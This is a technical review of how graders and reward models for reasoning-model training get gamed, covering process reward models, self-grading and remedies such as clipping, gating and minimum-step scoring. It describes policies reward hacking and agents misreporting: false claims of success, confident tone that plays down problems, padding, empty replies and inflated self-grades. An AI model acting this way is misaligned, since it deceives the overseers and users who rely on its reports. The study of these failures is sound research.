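Of the rewrites tested in *Gaming the Judge*, false claims of success had the largest effect. They are also the hardest for a grader to dismiss, because they look the same as honest ones until someone checks them. Falsely blaming a poor result on a slow or confusing website also worked, raising Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate by 7.8 points.

A confident tone had a smaller effect. Rewriting the reasoning to sound more competent, without adding claims, raised the false-positive rate by 5 to 10 points. Another trial compared two live agents on 50 tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play down problems. They succeeded about equally often, but two graders overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. The confident agent could also describe real problems as minor, so tone alone may not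 explain all of the overstatement.

Stock phrases that suggest checking or careful thought had mixed effects on graders. In *Gaming the Judge*, making an agent's reasoning sound slow and careful had relatively little effect on a grader that could also see the agent's actions and screenshots. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, put a "let me think about it" phrase between two answers and found that graders from DeepSeek shifted towards the later answer. They suspect that the models treat whatever follows such a phrase as a considered conclusion. These results suggest that the phrases matter most when the grader has little other evidence, which is often the case when it grades reasoning.

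Graders' best-known weakness is favoring long or padded reasoning, though some graders now largely avoid it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) reworded and padded solutions for two open process reward models, and the scores nearly always moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. General-purpose graders seem more vulnerable. When Jayarao and colleagues lengthened the worse of two responses, Qwen3-4B's verdict stayed the same 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 graders of several types, and 21 failed when it changed the prompts and responses. Changes to the style of responses did more damage.

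A grader that ignores style may still fail to follow the logic. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with the wrong questions. Of the two step graders, Skywork's typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while Qwen's score barely changed. When the error was a false assumption, the Qwen grader gave some solutions the lowest possible score and barely changed its scores for others.

They also used a computer search to find 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings it found were mostly connecting words such as "therefore" and formatting marks, and they raised a small Skywork grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same search raised a larger Skywork grader's average only from 0.29 to 0.35, and it failed on the Qwen grader. That grader's total was its lowest step score, so raising one step's score did not raise the total if another step's score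 fell.

### Graders that share the policy's weights

A grader often checks an answer by solving the problem itself, so it will tend to pass a wrong answer that matches its own. In the extreme case, if the grader had the same weights as the policy and both solved the problem in the same way with no randomness, the grader would repeat every mistake the policy made and pass them all.

Real pairs of models are less extreme, but their errors do overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, pairs that shared a developer or an underlying architecture agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors,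 even across developers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Using a different company's model as the grader therefore removes only some of the shared errors.

Familiar wording may add to the problem. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models score text higher when it is more predictable to them. A model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition.

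Their own experiments isolate a different effect, in which a model rates a patch less accurately when it has just written it. The researchers asked models to write code patches and rate them, and used tests to see which patches worked. When a model saw its own patch in a fresh conversation, as if a user had supplied it, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When it wrote and rated the patch in the same response, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because it overrated broken code. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, and explicitly telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

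So the model could grade its own work well on this task, but it graded worse in the same conversation, which is where the simplest self-reward does its grading. Grading in a fresh conversation is an easy improvement, though it can't help with a mistake that the model would make again from scratch.

The bias was also much weaker, or absent, when the models rated code by other models or by people. A developer who tests a self-grader on a fixed set of examples it didn't write would therefore overestimate how well it will grade its own work.

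### From a shortcut to a habit

This kind of test can prove that a shortcut exists because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Whether training will find the shortcut depends on what the policy already writes, so the policy is far more likely to develop a habit of closing with a confident sentence than of writing a particular 100-token string. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from their survey. They found that the harm from a grading error depended less on how often it occurred than on whether the policy could find and reproduce it.

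A fixed set of test responses also goes out of date as the policy changes. In one cited study, a grader with no reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Accuracy on fixed examples is still a rough guide to whether a grader will improve a policy. In another study, graders that were right at most 81% of the time made a policy worse, and graders that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

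A grader can pass these tests and still reward a shortcut, because researchers can test only the changes they think of. Rewording and padding barely changed the scores given by the step graders that Tiwari and colleagues tested, yet policies trained against those graders still raised their scores through style.

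## Training experiments with a separate model that scores each step

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, first proved useful for choosing among finished solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of model-written maths solutions, released the marks as a dataset called PRM800K, and trained a grader on them. Given many solutions to one problem, such a grader picks the one whose steps score best overall. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their own grader on PRM800K and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters got 42.4% right in a single attempt. Taking the most common of 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4%, and taking the answer that the grader rated best raised it to 62.6%.

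This kind of grader worked less well as a training reward. *DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because of reward hacking.

### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

A flaw in the grader does limited damage when the grader is only used to select among candidates, because the policy that writes them never changes. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates can make any kind of solution at most 1,024 times as common. If the policy writes a nonsensical solution that the grader overrates once in a billion attempts, selection will return it at most about once in a million. Training has no such limit, because each update builds on the previous one.

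The survey of published comparisons by Liu and colleagues finds that step graders often beat whole-solution graders at selecting solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome-level rewards can do better. The survey suggests that step scores are noisier, perhaps because too few steps have labels.

Cheng and colleagues point to a more specific mismatch in how step scores are combined. Selecting among solutions typically means rating each by its lowest step score, since one bad step can ruin a derivation, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Developers were therefore choosing graders for their performance under the first rule and then training with the second.

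### Adding up the scores

As in *DeepSeekMath*'s version of step scoring, each step normally gets credit for its own score and every later one. If the grader gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ and the solution has $n$ steps, the return at step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 reduce the weight of distant steps. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum, so any extra step with a positive score raises it.

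In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with an outcome reward plus the sum of the scores a separate model gave its steps. In one example, the trained model was asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which did nothing to solve the problem but scored 0.98 and 0.96. The solution later degenerated into single words and emoji. Even "Step nothing" scored 0.13, and the total came to 146, while a correct answer was worth 5.

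The policy's accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% over one pass through the training data. With outcome rewards alone, it rose from 24.9% to 30.6%.

Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated or meaningless steps. Some padded versions still outscored the originals when the score included a fixed penalty per step or was averaged over length. Normalizing the scores only delayed the decline in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

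Their first working remedy was clipping. It subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and turns any positive result into zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, "Understand pattern" would get a reward of 0 and "Step nothing" would get −0.77. Bad steps can then lower a policy's total reward, but adding steps can't raise it.

The other remedy was differencing. It drops the last step's score and pays each earlier step its own score minus the next one:

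$$r'_k = r_k - r_{k+1}$$

The step just before the last keeps its full score. When the trainer adds these differences from step $k$ onwards, everything cancels except $r_k$, so each step is credited with only its own score, however many steps follow.

Clipping and differencing together brought accuracy to 31.4%, which is 0.9 points better than outcome rewards alone, or about 43 more problems solved out of the 5,000 in the test set. The two remedies therefore helped mostly by undoing the damage from the raw scores. Their small advantage over outcome rewards recurred across six models, with one exception on one measure.

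### Taking the lowest score instead

Cheng and colleagues brought the selection rule into training, in a method they call PURE. Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score in the solution. The return becomes

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. The return therefore stays within the range of a single step score, however long the solution is.

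In practice, PURE uses a smoother version that needs no change to the rest of the training code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then adds them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step and the sum becomes the minimum. Training used $T = 0.1$.

One of their training examples shows the difference. The problem is to rotate one point in the complex plane by 45 degrees around another. The policy took three steps to think about the method and six to work through the problem, making mistakes from the fifth step on. The table gives the returns before any comparison with sibling rollouts. The softened column uses a temperature of 1, as in the published example, and the exact minimum follows from the formula.

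| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Exact minimum | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
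| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

When the step scores are summed, training makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that the grader rated favorably. The thinking steps add 2.71 to the total and the solving steps subtract 0.17, so the policy would have scored higher by stopping after step 3. Under the softened minimum, training makes every step less likely, especially step 5, where the first mistake occurs. An outcome reward would also make the whole attempt less likely, but it would not penalize any step more than the others.

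The grader was mostly right here, since it gave the faulty steps negative scores. The problem came from the arithmetic applied afterwards. Its score of 0.70 for step 6 is more debatable because that step builds on a mistake. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) handles such cases by giving zero to every step after the first incorrect one.

But using the minimum step score can still reward stopping early, because a policy that often makes mistakes can raise its lowest score by attempting less. The three thinking steps alone would have scored 0.75, the lowest of their scores, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt.

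### Three ways to score well without solving the problem

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the step scores made training collapse at training step 25, even in a run that also had outcome rewards for some problems. By training step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum kept training stable for more than 200 training steps.

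Their policies found three shortcuts. One was to think about a problem without solving it, as we would expect from the rotation example. When asked to compute $1/\cos^2 10° + 1/\sin^2 20° + 1/\sin^2 40°$, which equals 12, a policy wrote seven neatly titled steps about which identities to apply but never substituted any numbers.

Another shortcut was to write the whole solution as one giant step. It arose because an earlier version of the trainer compared a rollout with its siblings by subtracting their average step score once for every step. If that average were 0.1, a ten-step solution would lose 1.0 and a one-step solution only 0.1. The grader split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. One such solution, a long unbroken block of working, gave a triangle's median as $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, when the right answer is 30. Changing the comparison so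 that it no longer depended on the number of steps removed this shortcut.

Using the minimum did not remove the last shortcut. In every run that relied on step scores alone, the policy eventually gave empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at step 270, when accuracy dropped sharply while the step scores rose. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the grader's design: it scores each step from left to right without access to what follows, so it can't distinguish a harmless opening from a complete reply. They suggest that graders that write a critique first might do better, but they did not test this.

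A more accurate grader of the same design would probably not have helped much, because finding errors in real attempts is a different skill from noticing that there is no attempt. The grader in these experiments had the best published average on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, with an F1 score of 57.5 against the previous best of 56.5.

Outcome rewards didn't prevent every failure either. In a run that combined them with doubled step scores, Qwen2.5-7B began producing long, highly repetitive solutions at training step 361 that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker passed them, and the step grader's training data contained no such repetition. The run collapsed by training step 365. Treating repetitive solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the model then repeated itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

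### Whether the answers got better

Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of reward: step scores using the minimum, outcome rewards, and a mixture of the two in which the trainer knew the answers to only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward only | Step scores only | Step scores plus 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
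| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with step scores alone, but the five results it lists average 48.3%. By either figure, step scores roughly matched outcome rewards, and the runs that used them reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps.

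The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small test. With the mixed reward, the policy scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, compared with 60.0% with each of the other two rewards. That gap of nine problems accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points by which the mixture beat outcome rewards. On the other four benchmarks, the advantage for this policy averaged only 0.6 points. The other two policies also did better with the mixture, and most or all of their improvement came from outside AMC23, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

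The reported scores also come from the best saved version of each policy. For the runs trained on step scores alone, that version was saved before the policy stopped attempting the problems. A developer without an answer key would have trouble knowing when to stop training, because the step scores were still rising. Having even a tenth of the answers helps, and in the main experiment it kept training as stable as having all of them did.

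The savings are also smaller than they look. The 7-billion-parameter grader must read every rollout, so 30% of the training steps takes more than 30% of the computation. Training the grader required PRM800K's human labels, which took far more work than writing down the final answers to 8,000 problems.

### Tasks on which no process reward helped

Step scores should be most useful when correct answers are rare. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) built two sets of puzzles where this is the case. Puzzles in the first set list price comparisons between restaurant dishes and ask for the price of one dish. Puzzles in the second set list rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. About half of the puzzles don't give enough information, and in those cases the model should answer "Unknown" or "No".

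Three small Qwen models trained on the price puzzles with GRPO and an outcome reward learned to answer "Unknown" every time, so they got every unanswerable puzzle right and every answerable one wrong. Liu, Dhole and colleagues then tried many ways of rewarding the reasoning. They split it into steps by sentence, line or explicit tags, and scored the steps with a language model, with rules that checked the intermediate values, and with measures of the policy's uncertainty. They also tried rewarding the reasoning separately from the answer and mixing the two rewards. None of these methods gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either set of puzzles.

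They give no figures for these attempts and don't mention using a trained process reward model, so this is weaker evidence against step graders in particular. But the rule-based version didn't help either, even though a rule that compares an intermediate price with the true one is much harder to fool than a neural grader. So reward hacking can't be the whole explanation for the failure of process rewards. If a policy almost never produces a correct chain of steps, even an accurate score has little good behaviour to reinforce.

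Adding a correct worked solution to each group of rollouts, as if the policy had written it, raised accuracy on the price puzzles from 50% to 99.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest model reached only 60.6%. The method requires a full solution to every training problem, not just a final answer.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues also found that a plausible process reward for one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to the other. Trained graders have a similar limitation. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared two process reward models on a varied set of reasoning tasks, using the lowest step score, which it calls standard practice. It notes that because the models were trained only on mathematics, their scores may be of limited use on other tasks.

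### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

Another approach is to keep the outcome reward in charge, since step scores make a poor main reward, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. Under gating, the rule that Li and colleagues proposed for easy rewards such as brevity, a rollout gets credit for its reasoning only if its answer is correct. *ReCode* (2025) does this for programming, where the code must pass its tests before a trained grader's score for the reasoning counts. In simplified form, the reward is

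$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{answer}} = 1] \cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, use a stricter version for a model that reasons about images, in which the scores are multiplied:

$$R = 0.9\,(R_{\text{judge}} \cdot R_{\text{think}} \cdot R_{\text{answer}}) + 0.1\, R_{\text{format}}$$

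Here $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the model chose correctly between reasoning at length and answering directly. $R_{\text{think}}$ is the average of three yes-or-no checks by a language model: whether the logic holds, whether the facts are right, and whether the reasoning leads to the answer. Both gates apply to a score for the whole reasoning, but the same rule could apply to step scores.

The mask problem from earlier shows what a gate blocks. Suppose the grader gives higher marks for padding, and rollouts B and D are now padded. The marks are again invented, and the product leaves out the judging and format terms.

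| Rollout | Answer score | Reasoning score | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, gated sum | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, right | 1 | 0.7 | +0.68 | +0.83 | +0.63 |
| B: unsound but padded, right | 1 | 1.0 | +1.19 | +1.15 | +1.31 |
| C: sound but unfinished, wrong | 0 | 0.5 | −1.36 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| D: unsound but padded, wrong | 0 | 1.0 | −0.51 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

With a plain sum, padding gives D a much higher reward than C. Either gate removes that benefit because neither rollout has the right answer. Empty replies and endless thinking would fail for the same reason. B still gets a higher reward than A because both answers are correct, so the gate keeps B's inflated score. Multiplying makes this worse because it removes the equal credit that A and B would otherwise get for being right.

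The gate offers the least protection when every rollout is correct. *ReCode* presents the reward differences within such groups as a benefit, because they let training favour better reasoning. But the update then depends only on the grader's scores, so even a slight bias towards padding has its full effect under GRPO. When every rollout is wrong, gating removes the training signal that step scores were meant to provide.

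Shu and colleagues tested how much the combination rule matters, using a model with 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks of visual reasoning.

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Average of the judging, thinking and answer scores | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| Product of the three | 49.4% | 63.8% |

Multiplying the extra scores into the reward did better than rewarding the answer alone, while averaging them in did slightly worse. The average gave the answer only a third of the weight, so a wrong answer could still earn two-thirds of the full reward. Some of the gap between the two methods may come from that low weight rather than from the lack of a gate that withholds reward from wrong answers. Across four benchmarks, the thinking reward improved on the answer-only baseline by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

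Grading with yes-or-no checks beat grading on a continuous scale by 2.1 points on MathVision and 4.4 on LogicVista, which Shu and colleagues attribute to the grader making fine distinctions inconsistently. Replacing the grader with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, lowered results by only about one point. The product is less strict than it looks, because reasoning that fails one of the three checks still keeps two-thirds of the thinking score.

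Shu and colleagues also report that the reasoning stayed consistent with the answers during training, whereas it became less consistent with them when only the answer was rewarded. But their reward included consistency, so a policy could have improved its consistency score by writing reasoning to suit the answer.

### Letting the score fade out

A softer safeguard is to give the reasoning score less weight when it looks unreliable. *SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the average reasoning score of right answers, $\mu_c$, with that of wrong answers, $\mu_w$, in each group of rollouts. If the wrong answers have the higher average, the method multiplies the reasoning score by $e^{\mu_c - \mu_w}$. It also gradually reduces the score's weight during training.

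Both safeguards are fairly mild. If wrong answers average 0.9 and right ones 0.5, the multiplier is still 0.67, and with scores between 0 and 1 it can never fall below 0.37. The comparison also needs at least one right and one wrong answer, so it can't detect a bad score when every answer is wrong. The other safeguard lowers the weight to 37% of its starting value over training. This reduction has no effect in groups where every answer earns the same outcome reward, because GRPO cancels the weight.

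The safeguards still helped. On MathVista, a test of maths with images, a Qwen2.5-VL-7B policy scored 69.9% with outcome rewards alone and 67.4% with an unprotected reasoning score added. Fading the reasoning score raised the result to 70.2%, and using both safeguards raised it to 71.3%. But on another benchmark, MathVerse, adding the unprotected score improved the result from 45.3% to 46.3%, and using both safeguards raised it to 48.8%.

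Gradually reducing the weight on the process reward to exactly zero avoids the cancellation. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this with agents that edit video. When the weight was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result, much like the maths policies that thought without solving. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 gave an average score of 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. These agents also reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than those trained with a fixed weight.

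The gain in results was therefore tiny, though a developer might still want the extra inspection and reflection for their own sake. It is hard to predict from these experiments whether larger models would gain more, because the policies trained by Cheng, Gao and Xu, Liu and Dhole, Fan, Shu and their colleagues had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The strongest policy that Gao, Xu and colleagues tried already solved 83.3% of MATH, and training it with both outcome rewards and corrected step scores added less than 0.1 points. Harder problems would leave more room for improvement, but they would also produce more groups with no correct answer to counter the grader's errors.

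## Training experiments in which the model grades its own reasoning

A step grader needs thousands of human labels, and it stays the same while the policy it grades keeps changing. A policy that grades its own work needs little extra and can become a better grader as it learns. But training then changes the grades as well as the work, and the policy may learn to inflate its grades because that is usually easier than writing a better solution. The experiments differ mainly in what they use outside the policy to keep its grades accurate.

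### When the grade is the whole reward

Africa and Ting studied the extreme case, in which nothing does. Their proof concerns a policy that makes a series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each. They assume that one action, such as writing "1" as the grade, is always available and always earns the full reward. They also assume that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is below 1 because the work is imperfect.

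A policy that always takes the full-marks action earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, here below 1. No policy can earn more. A policy that does honest work once and then behaves as profitably as possible earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

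If honest work earns 0.7, the policy gives up 0.3 in reward with each honest decision. This follows almost directly from the lemma's assumptions, which a policy that writes its own reward meets on any task it can't do perfectly. The lemma describes the best policy under such a reward but doesn't establish whether training will find it. It also doesn't predict that answers get worse. The reward ignores the answer, so a policy could write an excellent one and give it full marks.

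To see what training does, Africa and Ting compared three conditions.

| Condition | Does the policy write a grade? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The policy's own grade |

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

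On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05. Under Control, its external score was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. Selfgrade and Honest used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade counted toward the reward, so the extra 0.37 comes from rewarding the grade. The 0.55 probably overstates the model's overconfidence, because the external score measures word overlap, and a good summary in different words scores well below 1.

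Inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Africa and Ting suggest that policies inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks, where honest work looks less rewarding. Inflation also has a ceiling, because a policy that is right 80% of the time can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20 on average.

Mistral was an exception on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got 75% of the sums right. Perhaps the model could already add single digits and nothing in training removed that ability. This seems more likely than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up, because a right answer earned no reward in this condition.

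These grades covered short answers, so applying the result to reasoning is an inference. The proof still applies, because it doesn't depend on what is being graded. The experiment is weaker evidence, though reasoning is more like summarisation than arithmetic, since no simple rule can determine its quality.

In practice, a developer would probably add the self-grade to an outcome reward, and then the damage could be temporary. Once the model gives every rollout full marks, the self-grade is a constant that GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average reward, so training continues on the outcome reward alone. The harm comes earlier, while the self-grades still differ. If every rollout in a group is wrong but the model grades some 1 and others 0.6, the update reinforces the inflated grades of 1 along with everything else in those rollouts.

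Removing the grade from the reward reduced the inflation, but on summarisation more than half of it remained. Africa and Ting doubt that this separation will always be enough. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, a possibility their experiment didn't test.

### Grades that only rank

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had earlier trained a model on its own grades without this kind of collapse. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked responses the same way people had.

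The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and, in a separate step, graded each response out of 5 three times. For each prompt, the trainer paired the responses with the highest and lowest average grades and trained the model to prefer the higher-graded one. The improved model repeated the process.

Two differences from the Selfgrade condition explain why the grades didn't climb uncontrollably. Africa and Ting's update covered the grade as well as the answer, so it directly made high grades more likely, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained only on the responses. They also used the grades only to rank responses and discarded ties, so a model that gave everything 5 out of 5 would have produced no training data.

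With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4% after two. But the model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. This makes sense, since a model that can't solve a problem often can't tell which of its four attempts is best.

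### Paying for accurate grades

If the trainer has the correct answers, it can reward the policy for accurate grades rather than high ones. The policy then gets less reward when it gives full marks to a wrong solution.

In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to check and revise their own work. They had a model generate long solutions that included self-assessments and corrections, then fine-tuned it on suitable ones. They then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to make its assessments and revisions more accurate. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models trained this way corrected themselves about as well as systems that relied on an external reward model.

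Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, found a much cheaper way to obtain the grade. The policy writes no assessment at all. When it finishes a solution, the trainer looks up the probability it assigns to a reserved token $z$ that it never normally uses, and converts this into a score:

$$r_s = \beta\left(\log \pi(z \mid x, y) - c\right)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution, and $c$ is the token's average log-probability before training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = -23$, the values for two of the three models, a probability of about one in ten billion gives a score of 0, and about two in a million gives a score of 1. Even at a score of 1, the policy almost never writes the token.

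Training adds a penalty of $(r_s - r_v)^2$, where $r_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After this has made the self-score reasonably accurate, the trainer also uses it as a reward. It calculates one advantage from the verified answers, $A_v$, and another from the self-scores, $A_s$, and combines them:

$$A = 0.9\,A_v + 0.1\,A_s$$

When all answers in a group are wrong, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight on a reasoning reward if the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing. This trainer normalizes first, so the weight still applies, and the largest possible advantage in a group of 16 wrong rollouts is 0.39 instead of 3.87. The trainer also ignores the self-scores in any group where their standard deviation is below 0.1. If one rollout outscores 15 tied ones, the self-scores therefore have an effect only when the gap is more than 0.41.

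The table gives averages over maths benchmarks. Self-grading is the harmonic mean of the policy's accuracy in judging its own correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its own incorrect ones.

| Policy | Accuracy, outcome reward only | Accuracy, self-score trained but not rewarded | Accuracy, self-score trained and rewarded | Self-grading, outcome reward only | Self-grading, self-score trained and rewarded |
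|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 51.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 77.6% |

Self-grading improved greatly, though the comparison slightly overstates the gain because the outcome-only policies had to be prompted to judge themselves. Using the self-score as a reward improved the answers by only 0.4, 1.6 and 0.1 points. It barely changed self-grading, which was about as good when the trainer fitted the self-score without using it as a reward.

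The policy also doesn't seem to have any special insight into its own work. In the conference version of the paper, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate grader from the same starting model on 500,000 of the policy's solutions. It judged the policy's work slightly better than the policy did, at 78.9% against 77.6%, but the self-score needs at most one extra token. They also found that shorter solutions tended to get higher self-scores. Wrong solutions are usually longer, so length may be a sound clue, but it is also a surface feature that training could exploit.

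On general reasoning questions, self-grading reached only 65% to 70% accuracy during training. Using the self-score as a reward then made the policy's answers worse, so Yang, Liu and colleagues left it out. The correctness labels in that experiment came from a small language model, which may have made them too noisy to learn from. A self-score can therefore fail as a reward even when the trainer constantly corrects it, as it did here on the kind of task where developers most need an alternative to an answer key.

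### Self-graded proofs

Proofs have no answer key, so Shao and colleagues relied on DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, which was trained on mathematicians' scores. The mathematicians gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall with minor errors, and 0 if it was fatally flawed.

Before the policy had any training in self-assessment, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes in them. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded its self-assessment, a written analysis and a score, as well as the proof. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ the policy's own score. If the response has the right format, the reward is

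$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1 - |s' - s|\right) R_{\text{meta}}$$

The last factor, $R_{\text{meta}}$, is the verifier's score for the policy's written analysis. It depends on whether the flaws named in the analysis exist and whether they justify the score the policy gave itself. The next table shows the reward when the analysis gets the highest score.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy claims 1 | Policy claims 0.5 | Policy claims 0 |
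|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In each row, the accurate claim earns the most. A policy can't gain by writing a wrong proof and admitting that it's wrong, because that earns 0.24, while any correct proof earns at least 0.76. If the verifier is right, the policy no longer has the incentive to inflate its claims that it had in the Selfgrade condition.

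The incentive to be honest is still imperfect when the policy is unsure. Suppose the policy assigns probability $p$ to its proof being correct and $1-p$ to it being fatally flawed. Claiming 1 gives an expected reward of $p$. Claiming 0 gives $0.76p + 0.24m(1-p)$, where $m$ is the score its analysis would get if the proof were flawed. If the policy can describe the flaw perfectly, $m$ is 1 and claiming 1 gives more reward only when $p$ is above one half. If it only suspects a flaw and would get half marks for its analysis, claiming 1 gives more reward whenever $p$ is above one third, so the reward can favour claiming the proof is correct even when the policy's own estimate is that it is probably flawed.

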